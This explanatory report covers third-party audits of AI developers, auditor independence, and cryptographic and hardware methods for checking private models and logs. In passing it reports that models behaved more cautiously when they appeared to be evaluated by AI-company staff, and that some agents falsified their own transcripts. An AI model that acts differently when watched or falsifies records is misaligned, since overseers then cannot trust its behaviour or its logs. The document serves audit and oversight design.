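An audit under the Illinois law could stop at AAL-1 or reach AAL-2, depending on what the auditor considers necessary and whether the company agrees. Readers could compare reports more easily if the law required each one to state its level.

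### Who checks the auditors

A company that only needs a signed report has a reason to hire the auditor who charges the least and asks the fewest questions. A working auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would benefit if the accord required accreditation.

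Accreditation means that an outside body has checked an audit firm's competence. A register like California's can offer less assurance if firms only have to sign up. Illinois leaves the judgement to the company, which must find an auditor with "demonstrated competence".

Accreditation happens before an audit starts, so it can't show whether the audit was done well. Someone has to inspect the finished work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to do this for American accounting. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. It gets most of its funding from fees on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects.

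A similar board for AI could reopen a few of each firm's audits every year and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues put credible oversight of auditors first among their plan's requirements. But if a company has forbidden the auditor to copy documents or take notes, her files may not contain enough evidence for the board to repeat her work.

### Auditors paid by their clients

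Congress created the accounting board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that audit firms have a strong reason to be honest, because a single fraud can destroy one.

But Andersen's punishment came after Enron's investors had lost their money. Until then, Andersen could have lost Enron as a client by being honest. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The threat of ruin is also weaker when nobody is likely to discover the mistake. A hidden debt eventually comes due, but a flaw in a safety test may never be found, or may be found only after an accident.

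The 2002 law left companies paying for their own audits, but it stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also had a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, choose the auditor. The White House accord uses part of this approach by having an independent board committee review compliance. But the companies only "aim" to hold the committee's first meeting by 31 January, and the December statement doesn't say who will choose the auditor.

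Letting the company choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 30% of qualified auditors would miss a certain serious problem. A company that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it talks to three before hiring, there is a 66% chance that at least one would miss the problem (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), and the company may be able to guess which one from the questions they ask.

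Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

The Illinois Senate's text already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's costs of running the law. The state could collect audit fees in the same way, assign an auditor to each company and pay the auditor itself. A company that disliked the findings could then complain but could not replace the auditor. The state would need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and its choices might come under political pressure.

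Financial auditors can also check a company's cash balance by writing to its bank. AI auditors usually have no outside party who can confirm what happened inside a company, and no payment scheme would give them one.

### Objections to required audits

Deeper audits cost more, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, although automation may reduce some of the expense. The Illinois revenue threshold exempts small companies. For the largest companies, the more serious problem may be that the maximum penalty is too low, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit could cost more than that. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI, not counting other expenses. A company that skipped its audit would probably commit several violations, since it would also have no report to publish, but the fines would still be small compared with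 its revenue.

Each auditor who can read a company's secrets adds a security risk, because they might leak the secrets or have their laptop stolen. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary would protect the secrets, but the auditor would have to check that it was accurate.

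**There are too few auditors.** The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complains that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins say more mildly that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

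The Illinois law allows firms to fill some of the gaps by working together or hiring specialists, and it gives them until 2028 to prepare. The White House gave companies four weeks when it announced its deadline on 3 December, so they are more likely to hire whoever is available.

More auditors wouldn't solve every problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko reports that Transluce recently gave models the same tasks while varying who the models seemed to be working for, and their behaviour changed. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor who tests a model from inside the company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the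 public does.

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle, but warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, which it says was probably too narrow to change what employers do.

The Illinois law is narrow in a different way. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime that a model commits without real human supervision, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that gave dangerous replies to thousands of people in separate conversations wouldn't meet this definition, so the audit could ignore it. The narrow focus lets the few qualified auditors concentrate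 on the worst outcomes. But a company could pass and advertise itself as independently audited, and most of its customers wouldn't know what the audit had left out.

The danger would be greater if a clean audit also protected a company in court. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that an early draft of that bill might have given developers of certified models some protection from civil lawsuits. A company with that protection would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and someone harmed by its model could lose a case because of an audit they had no part in. The Illinois law says its duties do not limit anyone's existing legal rights. A developer there could still show a jury its clean report, but the jury could also hear who chose the auditor and what the auditor had asked to see.

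## Technical ways to check evidence a company keeps private

Companies often refuse to show auditors their records or models because they might leak. Several technical methods let an auditor check a result without receiving the data or model behind it. Some also protect the auditor's secrets, such as test questions that a company could otherwise train its model to answer. The methods vary widely in cost and in how much the auditor must still trust the company.

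### Running the auditor's code on the company's data

In remote execution, the data stays on the company's computers and the auditor sends a program to run on it. For example, the program could calculate how often a hiring tool rejects applicants over 50.

1. The company gives her mock data, which are invented records with the same fields as the real ones.
2. She writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
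3. The company reads the program, checks that it returns only totals, and approves it.
4. The company's server runs the program on the real records and sends her the totals.

The auditor never sees an applicant's record, but she also has no proof that the server ran her program or that the records were complete. If the company approves the program before anyone knows the results, it can't use that approval to hold back an embarrassing one. But if it can also review the totals before they are released, it can withhold any of the audit's results. An agreement could limit that review, for example to blocking totals that cover fewer than ten people.

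These checks mainly take staff time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes remote-execution software called PySyft. The trial used public stand-ins for secret material: GPT-2 (an old, small language model) and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute the result. A real audit, with lawyers and a longer program, would probably need far more time for approval.

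OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists earlier pilots and partnerships with companies including Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on ways to run evaluations with private data and models.

### Releasing protected data once

P2NIA, a scheme that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues designed to avoid population bias, requires only one exchange between the auditor and the company. The auditor tells the company how many records she wants and which group she is concerned about. The company runs its model on its own records and lists each person's group, true outcome and predicted outcome. It then adds noise to this data, or trains a generator to produce synthetic data, and sends her the result. She calculates the gap between groups herself.

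To add noise, the company gives each value a fixed chance of changing at random. For a yes-or-no value, the chance of keeping the true answer is e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), where ε is the privacy setting from differential privacy. At ε = 1 this is 73%. Suppose the tool really approved 40% of women, and the company adds noise only to the decisions:

Approvals in the noisy data: (40% × 0.73) + (60% × 0.27) = 45.4%

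Corrected by the auditor: (45.4% − 27%) ÷ (73% − 27%) = 40%

The auditor can make this correction because she knows ε. But the noise makes her estimate less precise, and in this example she would need about five times as many records to match the precision she would get without it.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested P2NIA on two sets of US census data. Its estimates were much closer to the true gap than those of an auditor who had to guess the mix of people. However, their main results use ε = 10, a weak privacy guarantee that lets one person's record change the probability of a given release by a factor of up to 22,000. Accuracy fell at stricter settings, and on one dataset the synthetic versions gave unstable estimates at intermediate settings.

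In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, synthetic records hid racial gaps. P2NIA should be less likely to hide them because the company sets the generator to preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and prediction. But if the auditor later has a question about age or region, the synthetic data may not contain the answer.

The company also controls every step before the release, so it could run a fairer model than the one it uses on real applicants without leaving a trace in the data.

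### Hardware that signs a record of what ran

Some chips can run software in a secure enclave, a sealed-off area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an outsider can tell what is running inside. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then signs the hash with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, matches that of software the auditor has inspected, she can safely send in her encrypted test.

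Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestations to tie a test score to a particular model:

1. The auditor and the company check the enclave's attestation, then send in the encrypted test and the encrypted model.
2. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with signed fingerprints of the model and the test.
3. When people later use the model, another enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the published one and signs each reply.

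With the last step in place, a company couldn't get a good score with one version of its model and secretly serve another, as long as users checked the signatures. However, the attestation doesn't show that the test was good.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). Their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as normal use and more than 100 times slower. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.)

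Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. Enclave attestation can show that a company made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which avoid most of this extra computing. Trask and colleagues report that using the enclave on Nvidia's H100 adds less than 5% to the computing required, citing a 2023 Nvidia article.

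### Google's double-blind test

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a company's own commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google couldn't see the test questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve set that no model had processed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

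Keeping the questions from Google made it much harder for the company to prepare special answers. But a model can still detect a test from its wording. The evaluators would also need a check like Schnabl and colleagues' last step to confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

Both sides in such a test may want to hide parts of their code as well as their data. The design allows this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Gemini's software relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code.

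Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Google was the cloud provider in this pilot, and it was also the company whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the software exactly to confirm its fingerprint. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google had little reason to cheat in a public demonstration, but an auditor investigating a suspected violation should ask for an independent cloud provider and verifier.

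A company that tests its model in its own data centre also has the best opportunity to attack the hardware physically. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that the H100's enclave is meant to stop.

### Proving a calculation without showing its inputs

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated a result correctly from data nobody else can see. The proof is a file that anyone can check with a computer program, without trusting a chip maker.

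*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, an auditing method built on such proofs. The company first publishes fingerprints of its training data and its finished model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model. An auditor then sends a question as a program. The company runs the program on the same data or model and publishes the answer, with a proof that it ran the program correctly. The auditor learns the answer and the model's general design, but not the data or the weights.

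They tried several audits on small models. The costs are for computing the proofs, and checking one takes about 10 milliseconds.

| Audit | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank an item lower than it should? | Film recommender | $0.42 for an answer within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 point |
| Do any training images resemble a copyrighted one? | Image classifier trained on 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
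| How would the results change if the training data were different? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

The copyright audit cost about 10 cents per image, so auditing a billion images at that price would cost about $100 million.

Small models are common in hiring and lending, so proofs may be useful there first. For example, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a method for proving that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness rule without revealing the tree or the data.

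### Proofs for language models

Zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters are no longer "computationally prohibitive", the term *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* used in April 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a faster proof system and compares it with others, including Anthropic's FlashProve. The time for zkLLM, an older system, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

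| System | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is too much to add to every conversation but affordable for an audit. Proofs for 10,000 replies of this length would cost $640 and take one GPU about 11 days. But Solberg warns that roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable in its present form suits models whose weights are already public.

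FlashProve hides the model's weights, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. It doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots normally use to choose between likely words, and it wouldn't detect that the company had cut a reply short.

Both systems prove statements about a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original only 86% of the time. If a company proved facts about the modified model but served the original, the proofs wouldn't apply to what users saw.

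*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The company fingerprints all the intermediate numbers in a calculation and reveals a small selection of them. Each step takes milliseconds, but the check relies on an assumption about how internal numbers differ between models, and it reveals a few of the model's weights every time.

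Training is harder to prove because it involves much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation it covers for 512 tokens on its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. Preparing a fingerprint of the weights took roughly another half hour. A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion passages of that length, so a company could prove only a small sample of them.

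### A fingerprint for each day's log

An auditor can use the same kind of proof to check a company's records of past use. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day, and the company's software marks each one in which the chatbot broke a safety rule. At midnight the company calculates a fingerprint of the day's log and posts it on a public register that the company can't edit. It mixes a secret random number into the calculation so that nobody can use the fingerprint to test guesses about what the log contains.

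In October an auditor asks for June's failure rate. The company runs an agreed counting program on the 30 daily logs and reports:

1,200 failures ÷ 1,500,000 conversations = 0.08%

It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the program read logs matching the 30 fingerprints posted in June and computed these two totals from them. The auditor doesn't see any conversations.

If an employee had deleted 300 of the failures from the logs in July, the failure rate would have fallen to 0.06% (900 ÷ 1,499,700). But the edited logs would no longer have matched June's fingerprints, so the company couldn't have produced a valid proof.

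Now suppose that nobody edited the logs, but during June the logging software dropped another 800 conversations with failures before the company made each day's fingerprint. The true rate was:

2,000 failures ÷ 1,500,800 conversations = 0.13%

The proof of 0.08% is still valid because the company made the fingerprints from the incomplete logs. It would also be valid if the software had marked failures as successes, or if an AI agent had falsified its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Sometimes there is no log at all. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, logs requests only if customers switch logging on, according to noze.

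ZkAudit partly avoids this problem for training data because it also proves that the fingerprinted data produced the model. A company can't leave out a picture it used in that training, although it could alter the picture beforehand. Logs have no equivalent proof, since the chatbot works the same whether or not anyone records its replies.

The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log. If the company builds each fingerprint from a tree of smaller ones, it can prove that a particular conversation is in a day's log by revealing about 16 codes. She could then collect failures that users had saved and ask for this proof for each one. The log in the example lacks 800 of 2,000 failures, or 40%, so with ten saved failures she has about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 0.99). This assumes the software was as likely to drop the saved failures as any others. If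 she checked ten ordinary conversations instead, all of them would almost certainly be in the log.

The company might answer that a user's transcript is fake. Signed replies, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, would settle that argument.

Physical measurements are another way to find unrecorded activity. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes sensors that record a data centre's power use. Their readings are coarse, so they might reveal a large unlogged training run but not 800 missing conversations.

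### What works on the largest models

An auditor can now use remote execution on the largest models because the company runs the auditor's code on its existing computers. The other methods are more limited.

| Method | Largest or most relevant test | What the auditor must still trust | Usable on the largest models now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | GPT-2, in the 2024 trial | The company ran the approved code on complete, genuine data | Yes |
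| P2NIA | Small models trained on census records | The company used the real model and didn't select the records | Yes for decisions and scores, but untested for conversations |
| Secure hardware | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one H100 | The chip makers, and any code that nobody inspected | Not for models that need many chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters | The fingerprinted data was complete and accurate | Only for limited checks |

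*AViD Workshop 2026* says that current secure hardware generally can't handle models whose weights take up several terabytes, but this limit may not last. Trask and colleagues plan to try groups of connected chips next. The chips would have to encrypt the data they send one another, and the timing of their messages might still reveal something about the model's design.

Zero-knowledge proofs have improved quickly, so their limits may soon change. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that can tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. FlashProve already does some of this. For now, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where nobody will trust hardware, checks on a sample for systems that handle requests constantly, and secure hardware where people will trust the chips.

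Another way to check a sample is recomputation, in which someone with access to the model reruns a few hundred logged requests and compares the new answers with the logged ones. The answers can differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. Researchers at Harvard have built a prototype that deals with this. An auditor could ask for the rerun to happen on computers the company doesn't control, but the company would then have to trust someone else with its weights.
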